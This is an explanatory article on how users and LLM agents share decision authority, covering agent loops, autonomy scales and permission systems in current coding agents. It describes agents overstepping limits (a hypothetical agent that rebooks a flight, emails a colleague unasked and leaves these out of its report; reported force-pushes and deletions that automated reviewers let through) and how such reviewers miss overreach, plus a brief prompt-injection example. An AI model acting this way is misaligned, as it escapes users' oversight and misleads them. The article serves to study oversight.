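# How users and LLM agents divide control while an agent works

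## What happens in an agent's execution loop, and who can decide at each step?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and generates text. An LLM agent is a system that uses such a model to work on a task by taking actions. Software around the model, called the harness, offers it a set of tools, carries out the actions it selects and returns the results so that it can select the next action. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code edit files and run commands this way, and other agents search the web, answer email or book travel. A person who gives an agent a task hands over a long series of decisions, most of them small, and there are many ways to divide them among the person, the agent and rules written in advance.

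The model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and supply its arguments, such as the recipient and body of an email. The agent's environment is everything it can read or change through its tools. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for saving and restoring an agent's work, divides the environment into the files and running programs on the machine where the agent works, and the records that outside services hold, such as a calendar or a database. Shared state is the part of the environment that both user and agent can see and change, such as a document, a codebase or a travel itinerary. A user event is anything the user does that the agent can respond to, such as a message, an edit, a click or a stop command.

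*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the execution loop of OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with other instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model returns a message, which may be an answer or a question, and control goes back to the user. One turn covers everything from the user's request to that message.

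In this basic cycle, the user acts only at the start and the end. The user can intervene in between only if a developer has built in a way to do so. Decision authority is the power to decide whether and how a step happens, and different parties can hold it at different steps. The user or the agent may hold it. The decision may also come from a standing rule (an instruction set in advance to allow, ask about or refuse a type of action) or an automated reviewer (a second model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user).

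### A meeting moves from Friday to Monday

Suppose a user in London keeps her itinerary in a document that she and an agent can both edit. It lists two meetings for Friday: a video call with a supplier at 10:00 and a budget meeting in Berlin with her colleague Tomasz at 14:00. She has a flight to Berlin that morning. She types, "Push the Friday one to Monday and sort out the travel."

The agent takes "the Friday one" to be the Berlin meeting. It reads her calendar, where the only Monday entry is a tentative "school run" at 08:00. It then searches fares and finds a 07:00 flight for £52 more than she has paid and a 10:30 flight for £140 more. By the time it rebooks her on the 07:00, the extra cost has risen to £60. It changes the itinerary, emails Tomasz the new time, and reports: "I moved your Berlin meeting to Monday at 14:00 and updated your travel."

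### One turn, step by step

The interface determines how the user's sentence reaches the agent. AG-UI (Agent–User Interaction Protocol) is an open standard for this connection, supported by agent frameworks from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. It separates the agent from the application, the program the user sees. According to AG-UI's *Architecture*, the application displays the agent's work, runs its own tools, keeps the shared state and decides which actions need the user's consent.

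The turn begins when a user event arrives. The application opens each run, which is one request and the agent's response to it, with a single message. According to AG-UI's *Run Input*, this message carries the conversation so far, the tools the application offers, any background information and the current shared state. Here it would contain the user's sentence and a copy of the itinerary. The developer has already decided which user events start a run. If the user had dragged the Berlin meeting to Monday instead of typing, the agent might not have learned of the change until her next message. Dragging would also have shown exactly which meeting she meant, but not whether she wanted a new flight. *A Survey on Large Language Model based Human-Agent Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes such signals, which an agent infers from what people do, as unobtrusive to collect but ambiguous.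 *Meta Events*, Ecker's draft addition to AG-UI, proposes a way to record other signals, such as a thumbs-up, independently of any run.

Next the agent interprets the event. Its choice of meeting matters more than anything it does later, because moving the video call would have required no flight. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust, Observable, and Evolvable Agentic Systems Engineering*, argue that agents with missing information tend to guess the user's intent, which keeps the work going but lets it drift from what the user wanted. Their own agent, Fairy, operates phone apps. As it works, it separates sub-goals that are specific enough to carry out from those that need the user's input, and it waits for that input before pursuing them. On a benchmark of ambiguous and complex tasks that they designed, Fairy beat the best rival by 33.7% on completing users' requirements, although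 that figure reflects Fairy's whole design and not only its questions. The user can therefore decide at this step only if the agent asks. A standing rule could require it to ask whenever two entries match. An automated reviewer is less likely to help, because a misread request looks like an ordinary flight change to a reviewer that examines only proposed actions.

The agent then retrieves data. It decides which sources to consult and when to stop looking, within the access that the user or a standing rule has granted. Reading a calendar or a fare list changes nothing in it, but what the agent retrieves determines which options the user can consider. She cannot choose the 10:30 flight if she never hears of it. Retrieved text can also contain instructions to agents, such as a command on a fare page to book the premium ticket. Under AG-UI's *Tool Calls*, an application must not treat text inside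 a tool result as instructions carrying the user's authority.

Once the agent has the fares, it proposes an action. The model writes a tool call that names the booking tool and fills in the flight and payment details. AG-UI delivers this call as a stream of events. The first opens the call, later ones carry the arguments in pieces, and the last closes it. The application must not act on the arguments before the call closes, because they are incomplete until then. The agent decides what to propose and in what order, for instance whether to change the flight before or after writing to Tomasz.

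Someone or something must then authorise the call. Anthropic lists "permission gating" among the functions of Claude Code's harness. The harness may apply a standing rule, consult an automated reviewer or show the user an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse one action before it runs. If nobody has set up a check, the harness runs the call, so the agent has in effect authorised its own action.

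In AG-UI, the application cannot send the user's answer to an approval prompt in the middle of a run. Under AG-UI's *Interrupt Resume*, the run instead ends with a list of the answers required, and a new run begins once the user has supplied them or declined to. What the user experiences as one turn can therefore span several runs. In an example from AG-UI's *Interrupts*, the user is asked whether to send an email to a particular address and may approve it, refuse it or rewrite the message first. If the user rewrites it, the new arguments replace the agent's version entirely.

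AG-UI's slogan for this division of labour, "the agent proposes, the application disposes", is accurate for tools that the application runs. But an agent can also run tools on its own side, in which case the application only receives the result. If the flight-booking tool is one of these, the user gets a say only where the agent's developer has made the agent stop and ask. Under AG-UI's *Specification*, applications should obtain explicit consent before running a tool call with side effects, and they must not present an action as user-approved when it was not. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation and "must" an obligation, but the protocol cannot enforce either rule.

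Once authorised, the action runs, but there may still be a decision to make because conditions can change between proposal and execution. When the fare rose by £8, the agent could have gone ahead, looked for another flight or returned to the user. The airline's system can also reject the booking. It may not be obvious that a call has failed. The working draft of AG-UI's next version adds an error marker to tool results as they stream in, but according to the draft, a missing marker does not prove that the call succeeded.

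The shared state changes next. AG-UI's *State Management* describes two ways to send a change. A snapshot replaces the whole state, and a delta lists only the parts to alter. A delta suits a small change, such as moving one meeting in a long itinerary. The user can also edit the state, and if she does so while the agent is working, the two versions may conflict. Developers have to devise their own rule for which one prevails. It can also be unclear whether an entry is a plan or something that has already happened, because an agent may write a proposed email into the state for the user to approve. The airline holds the actual booking, so the itinerary could show the 07:00 flight while the airline's records still have the user leaving on Friday. The agent's updates come from outside the application, so AG-UI requires applications to validate what they read from the state before acting on it,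 as with any other outside input.

Finally, the user sees the change. The application controls how much of the agent's trace (the record of its steps, reasons and screenshots) appears on screen, and the agent decides when to write its closing message and what to include. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, work in Claude Code's ordinary prompted loop stops when Claude judges that it has finished the task or needs more context.

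### The decisions in the example

The user typed one sentence and read another. Between the two, the agent settled at least fifteen questions.

| Step | Question | What the agent did | Who else could have decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret | Which meeting is "the Friday one"? | Chose the Berlin meeting | User |
| Interpret | What time on Monday? | Kept 14:00 | User |
| Interpret | Does the request include telling Tomasz? | Assumed so | User; standing rule on email |
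| Retrieve | Whose calendars matter? | Read only the user's | User; standing rule on access |
| Retrieve | Does a tentative entry block the time? | Assumed not | User; standing rule |
| Retrieve | How many fares are enough? | Stopped at two | User; standing rule on travel |
| Propose | Which flight? | Chose the cheaper one | User; standing rule on travel |
| Propose | Rebook before Tomasz agrees? | Rebooked first | User; standing rule |
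| Propose | Ask Tomasz or tell him? | Told him | User |
| Authorise | May the agent spend the money? | Went ahead unchecked | User; spending limit; automated reviewer |
| Authorise | May it write in the user's name? | Went ahead unchecked | User; standing rule; automated reviewer |
| Run | Is the booking still acceptable at £60? | Paid it | User; spending limit |
| Update | Is the new time confirmed or provisional? | Entered it as confirmed | User |
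| Report | What does the user need to know? | Left out the fare, the school run and the email | User, by asking for more detail |
| Report | Is the task finished? | Stopped without waiting for Tomasz's reply | User |

Approval prompts before the booking and the email would have shown the user the flight, its price and the message to Tomasz. A prompt reading "Change to Monday 07:00 for £60?" might even have helped her notice if the agent had chosen the wrong meeting. But it would not have shown her the 10:30 flight, or that the agent had treated the school run as movable.

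### Authority, ability, initiative and responsibility

Being able to take an action does not give an agent decision authority over it. The agent could email Tomasz because the user had connected her mail account, but that did not mean she wanted this email sent. She had asked only for the meeting to be moved and for help with travel. The email may count as overreach, an action beyond what the user asked for or authorised, even though the agent had every technical permission it needed.

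Developers can limit an agent by restricting its authority or its abilities. According to Bolin, Codex does both. Its prompt includes instructions on when to ask the user for permission, which restrict the agent's authority but not its abilities. It also runs shell commands in a sandbox that limits which files and network connections they can reach, so the agent cannot use those commands to reach anything else. The sandbox does not cover tools from outside providers, which have to supply their own safeguards. AG-UI similarly lets an application add or withdraw tools according to the user's permissions. Withdrawing a tool is more reliable than giving an instruction because it does not depend on the model following it, but it also blocks actions the user wants, as when an agent with no email tool cannot send a message the user asked for.

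Initiative is the power to start. In the example, the user had the initiative and the agent made nearly all the decisions that followed. But an agent could also notice on its own that the Friday flight clashes with another appointment, draft a change and wait for the user's approval. It would then have initiative but no authority over the booking. How often an agent acts unprompted is therefore a poor guide to how much it gets to decide.

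Responsibility concerns who answers for the result and who bears the consequences. The user pays the £60 and has to apologise if Tomasz is busy on Monday, although she made neither decision. Her employer might also be responsible if it chose the agent and set the travel rules. Zou and colleagues list "accountability gaps" among the risks that grow as agents become more autonomous, and they see letting people override or halt an agent as a way to ensure accountability. This seems right only for decisions that a person notices in time. When a tool call goes to the user for approval, AG-UI records the agent's proposal, the user's answer with any edits, and the outcome, so someone can later establish who chose what. The choice between the two Friday meetings was never a tool call, so that record would have no separate entry for it.

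## What do levels of autonomy say about who is in control?

Listing decisions one by one, like the fifteen for the trip to Berlin, is impractical for every product and task. Researchers have long summarised how people and machines divide control as a level of autonomy. A level can describe a single action quite well, but it works much less well for an agent that reads, makes bookings and writes emails in one run.

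### From undersea vehicles to software

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out the best-known scale of autonomy in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its ten levels run from a computer that gives no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person. In the version printed in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), the computer offers a complete set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting, and the levels differ in how much it tells the person. It must report what it did at level 7, reports only if asked at level 8, and reports only if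 it decides to at level 9.

An agent that asked the user to approve the 07:00 flight would be at level 5. The agent in the itinerary example fits level 9 better than level 7. It reported the booking after making it, but nothing obliged it to report, and it never mentioned the email to Tomasz.

This scale covers only making a choice and acting on it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. Designers can automate each to a different degree. The National Research Council had already given information its own scale, on which a system counts as more automated if, among other things, it filters what the person sees. At the extreme, it hides whatever it classifies as irrelevant. An approval prompt that left out the 10:30 flight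 would be an example of this filtering.

The effects of automation also depend on which function is automated. In the experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people and a computer performed worse when they generated options jointly than when either did so alone. If levels of automation formed a smooth progression, one would expect the joint results to fall between the other two. When the computer chose among the options, people had less work and a better grasp of the situation, although performance improved only slightly.

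### The work that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined the work that automation leaves to people, mainly in industrial plants but also in aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks. Skills and knowledge fade without use, yet an operator who has to take over probably faces an unusual fault and needs more skill than normal. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. People who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to learn it, but a sudden failure leaves no time for this.

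Monitoring is hard for different reasons. Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way of checking those decisions in real time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the most investment in operator training.

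Much of this applies to someone supervising an LLM agent, but the user often has more time. A plant operator may have minutes or seconds to respond, whereas a half-changed itinerary can often wait until the evening. Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. An agent that stops and waits therefore removes some of the difficulty, but the user must still notice that something is wrong and work out what the agent has done so far.

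### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define each level by the user's role. They use "autonomy" to mean the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement, and they treat this as a choice separate from capability. An agent that can only do arithmetic may be highly autonomous if it runs unsupervised all day, while a far more capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

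| Level and user's role | Who plans | Who acts | Controls the interface must offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | User | User, with help from the agent on request | Management of the plan; a way to call on the agent or approve its actions |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | Both, often in parallel | A shared view of progress; a way to hand control over in either direction |
| 3. Consultant | Agent, with the user's feedback | Mostly the agent | Ways to give detailed feedback as well as simple approval |
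| 4. Approver | Agent | Agent, after approval if the action is consequential | Approval prompts; settings for when they appear |
| 5. Observer | Agent | Agent | An emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues describe how a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States would work with an agent at each of five levels of autonomy. As an operator, she does the research herself while the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes her code. As a collaborator, she edits the agent's draft plan, does the data analysis and leaves the reading to the agent. She can also do any of the agent's steps herself while it is running, which is known as a takeover. As a consultant, she may not be able to take over. She comments on the plan and the findings, and the agent makes the changes. As an approver, she specifies in advance which actions need her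 consent, such as logging in to a database, and otherwise hears from the agent only when it cannot continue alone. As an observer, she can read a log of the agent's activity or shut the agent down.

A user who moves from consultant to approver gives up more control than the names suggest. When it is time to write the report, the agent asks a consultant what she wants from the report, but it shows an approver a format it has already chosen and offers others if she refuses. In the itinerary example, an agent might ask a consultant whether a low fare matters more to her than a later start, while it would show an approver the 07:00 flight and wait for a yes or no.

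The five roles also combine how often the agent needs the user's input with what the user can do without being asked, although developers can vary these separately. For example, a coding agent might work for an hour without asking its user anything, in files that she can open and edit throughout. It needs as little input as a level 5 agent but gives her some of the controls of level 2, so whether she is a collaborator or an observer depends on whether she steps in.

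### Authority over tasks and teams

*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) starts with who has authority to do what. Its metamodel is a template for describing how a software team works, including its members, tasks, products and rules. Each member, human or AI, may have the authority to carry out a task, break it into sub-tasks, start new tasks, and change the collaboration itself, for instance by altering who takes part or which constraints apply.

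These four kinds of authority underlie five levels. An agent at AL0 is a passive tool, and one at AL1 can only make suggestions. At AL2 it may carry out assigned tasks. At AL3 it may also divide up its assignment and start sub-tasks within it, but people still approve critical decisions. At AL4 it may reorganise the collaboration, under human oversight.

In this scheme, an agent's level depends on its situation, including its task and how the team combines its members' work. Hasan and colleagues illustrate this with a tool in which several agents help a user write and rank software requirements. While the tool is drafting requirements, the agents that play a developer and a quality tester are at AL1 because they only offer suggestions. When the tool ranks the requirements, the same two agents move up to AL2 because they produce their own rankings, which feed into the result.

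This scale comes closer to describing decision authority than the five user roles do. It distinguishes an agent that may change a flight from one that may also decide the trip needs a hotel and start looking for one. It gives less information about what the user can see or stop. At AL2, whether a person has to approve the agent's actions depends on the context, so one agent at that level might need approval before charging the user's card while another might not.

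Turning four kinds of authority into one number also loses information. An agent could have or lack each kind independently, which makes sixteen combinations, but the scale includes only four (agents at AL0 and AL1 both have none of the four kinds). The scale has no separate level for an agent that may start a task but not carry it out, such as one that drafts a flight change unprompted and waits for approval. Hasan and colleagues have also applied the scheme to only one tool so far, and have yet to specify how task, context and team structure determine a level.

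### One product at several levels

Suppose the user changes her agent's settings after the trouble over Berlin. The agent may read her calendar and search for fares without asking, but it must show her an approval prompt before booking. It may draft emails, but she has to send them herself.

| Activity | Who decides | Ten-level scale | User's role | Authority level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the calendar and fares | Agent | 7, if the trace always shows what it read | Observer | AL3 |
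| Booking | User approves or refuses the agent's proposal | 5 | Approver | AL2 |
| Emailing | User edits and sends the agent's draft | 4 | Operator | AL1 |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, emailing could count as AL2 if the task's output is the draft rather than the sent message. Even so, no single level fits all three activities, and "approver" describes only the booking. Averaging the levels would be meaningless, because the National Research Council did not intend them as an ordinal scale, let alone as quantities to add up. If the user swapped the settings for reading and booking, the product would have the same three levels, but it could spend her money without asking.

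The new settings also leave the agent to decide which meeting "the Friday one" is, because they cover reading, booking and emailing but not interpreting a request. As a collaborator or consultant, the user would see a plan that named the Berlin meeting and could correct it before the agent acted. As an approver, she might see the same plan, but the agent would not wait for her comments.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, found that autonomy differed far more between developers than between activities. Two people with the same product may have given it very different amounts of authority, which weakens the idea that a product has a level of autonomy at all.

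### Comparison, regulation and defaults

The scales still give people a shared vocabulary for comparing agents, which they need because they do not agree on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that OpenAI's definition emphasises accomplishing tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic's emphasises a model's control over its own process and tools. A buyer cannot learn from either definition what she will have to do herself, but she can get a rough idea from the five roles. Of the products available in June 2025, Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot at level 1, OpenAI's Operator at level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4. Level 2 means that the user of Operator is a collaborator.

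Levels can also help developers choose defaults. The National Research Council recommended lower levels of automation for decisions with more uncertain or risky consequences. For example, handing an aircraft over to another controller is predictable, but a pilot may misunderstand an instruction or be unable to follow it. By the same reasoning, an agent could search for fares without asking, but it should probably check with the user before telling Tomasz that a meeting has moved to Monday, since he may be busy then.

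Regulators already have some experience with levels. *Automation* (2003), part of the design guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, includes a list of them. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates". A developer would give an outside body the agent and evidence about how it interacts with users. The body would run its own tests and certify the highest level at which the agent can operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment.

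Other developers could use a certificate of this kind to learn what to expect from an agent, but a maximum level for the whole product would reflect the activity in which the agent acts most freely. For the travel agent, that is the fare search, which matters least. In the proposed test, evaluators would first run the agent without help, then add user involvement until it reached a target success rate, and base the level on the least involvement it needed. A better model would need less help and so receive a higher level, even if its developer still made it ask before every payment. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is a design choice independent of capability.

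Neighbouring levels may also differ little in risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs one simple approval first. If the user readily approves, the two are about equally risky.

Levels of autonomy may not predict what happens in real operations. In a reply to the automation researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems designers of real systems face.

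People may also struggle to apply the labels to their own work. Developers who piloted a 2026 survey found the five roles hard to interpret, probably because several involve reviewing or approving the agent's work. An operator may approve the agent's suggestions, a consultant reviews its plan, and an approver signs off on consequential actions. A developer who clicks "allow" twenty times a day could plausibly choose any of these roles. It would be easier to ask her what the agent may read, change, spend and send without her approval.

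## How do current agents settle which actions need a person's approval?

Current agents use approval prompts, standing rules, automated reviewers and sandboxes to settle which actions need a person's approval. A sandbox limits in advance what the agent's actions can reach, so nobody has to judge each action inside it.

Products often combine these arrangements. A travel agent could run in a sandbox that keeps it away from the user's work files, search fares under a standing rule, leave decisions about emails to a reviewer, and ask the user before booking. In Claude Code and in Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, standing rules generally apply first, and the reviewer handles only the actions those rules don't settle. A sandbox limits what a command can reach once it runs, which approval alone does not do.

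### Frequent prompts or an opaque reviewer

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set their own permissions, nearly all from research papers. They also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. The commercial agents tended either to ask the user repeatedly or to rely on a model whose decisions the user could barely see or control.

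ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval before every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. By contrast, its agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote machine, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking.

Approval settings did not always work as labelled. The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected for creating email drafts, Claude created one without asking, and the browser's log marked the call as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who had chosen that setting would have wrongly believed that she held decision authority. To be sure of stopping the behaviour, she would have had to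 cut off access to the tool.

Michael and Roesner identified three common aims in the research proposals: to spare the user work, to express permissions in a mathematically precise form, and to enforce them with software that gives the same answer every time. No proposal fully achieved all three. Of the twelve that spared the user work, five also enforced permissions predictably and two expressed them precisely, but none did both. This is partly because rules in plain language are easy for people to write, but a model may then have to interpret them. Michael and Roesner still think a system could achieve all three.

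Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. The commercial agents generally did better, with exceptions. For example, once a Claude Cowork session had access to a folder, the user could not withdraw that access from within the app.

### What Claude Code's auto mode lets through

Claude Code originally asked before most commands and file changes. Users approved 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic was concerned that people stop paying attention when they approve so many. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) presents the new mode as a middle ground between constant prompts and no checks.

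Auto mode has since become the usual starting mode in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, citing tests in which it caught more dangerous commands than people did. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans. According to the 2 December version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. Users and organisations can choose another mode, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

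The September version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out the order in which Claude Code decides about an action:

1. It checks the standing rules. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule produces an approval prompt, and an "allow" rule usually lets the action run.
2. If no rule applies, it lets the agent read files and edit those in the folder where it is working. A few protected files are exceptions, and the user gets a prompt the first time the agent tries to read something outside the folder.
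3. It sends everything else to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

Claude Code's auto mode suspends the user's broad permission rules while it is on and restores them afterwards. For example, a user tired of approval prompts may have allowed every command that starts a Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a project's tests, stay in effect.

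Under the second step, ordinary code edits need no prior approval, although they may be most of what the user wanted from the agent. Anthropic allows this because developers can review the edits afterwards with version control, which records each saved change to a project. Skipping approval here is a sensible way to save the user's time if she does check the edits later, but the reviewer will not assess the code's quality for her.

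### How the reviewer decides what the user has authorised

The reviewer sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue the reviewer into a bad decision, and the results of tool calls so that text from a web page or file cannot influence the reviewer directly. Adding both made an early version of the reviewer worse at catching overreach.

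This also hides information that a careful person would want. In the itinerary example, such a reviewer would see the request to "sort out the travel" and the call to book a 07:00 flight, but not the calendar with two Friday meetings or the list of fares with a later flight.

The reviewer applies written criteria in a fixed order. "Hard" rules block an action regardless of what the user has said, and the built-in hard rule covers sending sensitive data to outsiders. "Soft" rules block actions such as releasing software to customers, deleting cloud storage in bulk or destroying files that existed before the session. A soft rule can be overridden by an exception written in advance or by a user message that directly and specifically describes what the agent is about to do.

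In Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. A force-push replaces the history of a shared project with the agent's version and can erase other people's work. The same need for specific authorisation applies when the agent fills in a missing detail. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode should block this, because the job might have been the wrong one or belonged to someone else.

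A user can also set limits in conversation. If she says "don't push until I review", the reviewer should block any push until she lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides that she has finished reviewing. But the restriction is stored only in the conversation, and Claude Code may lose that message when it shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic therefore advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule.

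### After a refusal

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent learns of the block and looks for another way to do the task. The user sees a notification and can allow a retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to approval prompts. The user cannot change either threshold. An allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the session total. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt, so manual approval may last for only one decision.

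Some sessions, such as those that run automatically from a script, have no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a session when it reached the limit on refusals. By September, it refused the action but let the agent keep working. This saves the rest of the work, but repeated refusals no longer guarantee that anyone looks at what the agent was trying to do.

### Error rates of the first version

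In March 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, based on 10,000 tool calls by its employees' agents, and missed about nine of 52 real overreaching actions (17%). Anthropic has since moved auto mode's reviewer to a newer model, greatly extended its list of blocked actions and begun telling it whether a command would discard unsaved work. The tests it published in August used different material, so they do not show how much the 17% miss rate has changed.

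The 17% was a rough estimate even in March. With only 52 actions, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 9% to 30%, even if they had been a random sample. But Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they left out any overreach that nobody noticed.

The reviewer's designers partly chose how to balance missed overreaching actions against blocked harmless ones. A quick first check, told to block when in doubt, missed 6.6% of overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second check then reconsidered the actions the first had flagged. This removed nearly all the unnecessary refusals, but the two checks together missed more than twice as many overreaching actions as the first check alone.

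In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of a project). The agent tried to force-push, and the reviewer took the user's request as permission to overwrite the history. Sometimes the reviewer treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

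These mistakes are hard to avoid because people rarely describe every action they want. A reviewer that required exact instructions would block actions the user plainly meant, while one that accepts a general request has to guess what the request covers. Anthropic considered a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had been running Claude Code without checks, but arguably worse for those who had carefully examined every action.

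### Codex and Kiro

Codex relies more on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by default it has no network access and can usually write only to the current workspace. A separate policy determines when it must ask for approval. OpenAI describes policies under which Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set, asks only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never asks.

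In April 2026, OpenAI added an automated reviewer called Auto-review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, requests to leave the sandbox go to this reviewer instead of the user, while the sandbox's limits stay the same. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. Users would have had to answer the other 720 requests without Auto-review, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

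Auto-review correctly refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far. This result does not show that it is better than Claude Code's reviewer, which was tested separately on real cases. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and does not check what an agent does inside the sandbox. An agent may therefore be able to ruin a file in the user's workspace without requesting permission.

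*Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes a feature that Amazon released in November. Kiro users can already write rules to allow, ask about or deny an action. When the feature is on, a model reviews any action that these rules do not cover. It can let the action run, block it or, if it cannot decide, ask the user. After three steps in a row with a blocked action, Kiro goes back to asking the user and includes the reason for the block.

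In a week of use inside Amazon, rules settled around 70% of actions and the reviewer examined the other 30%. Of those it examined, it passed about 2% to the user and blocked fewer than 1%. Uncertain cases produced about 60 prompts per 10,000 actions, while three per 10,000 remained in OpenAI's example. The agents were doing different work, so the difference may have little to do with the reviewers, but Kiro's design does let the user decide doubtful cases before the agent has been refused several times.

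| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review | Kiro's Approve for me |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | File reads, edits in the working folder and actions that a rule allows | Actions inside the sandbox | Actions that a rule allows |
| What the reviewer can do | Allow or block | Allow or block | Allow, block or ask the user |
| When the decision returns to the user | After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session | When Codex stops after a refusal | When the reviewer is unsure, or after 3 blocked steps in a row |
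| On by default | Yes, in interactive sessions | No, as of mid-2026 | No |

### Rules about consequences

Most standing rules for coding agents refer to particular tools or commands. Software can check such a rule exactly, but the rule may not cover everything its author had in mind. For example, a Claude Code user can require approval for any command that begins with "git push", which sends changes to a shared copy of the project. According to Anthropic, the rule misses the same command if the agent puts an extra option before "push". Such rules are also of little use to people who don't know what git is.

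Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tried rules about consequences instead. The user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. In the itinerary example, "ask" for spending would require the agent to get approval before paying for a flight, a hotel or a taxi, whichever service it used to book them.

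To apply such a rule, a system needs information about what each tool does. Yan built a program that sits between the agent and its tools. When the program encounters a new tool, a language model reads the tool's name, its description and the inputs it accepts, and labels its possible consequences. The program stores these labels and checks them whenever the agent calls the tool. If several rules apply, the program applies the strictest one. If no rule applies or the model's confidence in its labels is low, the program prompts the user.

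Yan tested the labels on 120 tools that three people had already labelled by hand. In a simulation with a "never" rule for each type of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the rest. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The improvement was small because the model's confidence fell below the threshold for only three of the 120 tools, and most of its mistakes were among the tools above the threshold.

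Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rate on a typical set might be lower. Even so, a user who chooses "never" for deletion presumably expects that setting to always apply, and a rule that misses one tool in seven does not ensure that. Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

Labels describe a tool and not a particular use of it, so better labels would not solve every problem. If one tool can both read and delete files, a "never" rule on deletion either blocks harmless reading too or fails to prevent the deletion. Claude Code's reviewer avoids this by examining the actual call, but it has to judge each call anew. Choosing "ask" also leaves the decision to an approval prompt, and most people in Yan's separate user study chose it for most categories.

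### Who holds the authority

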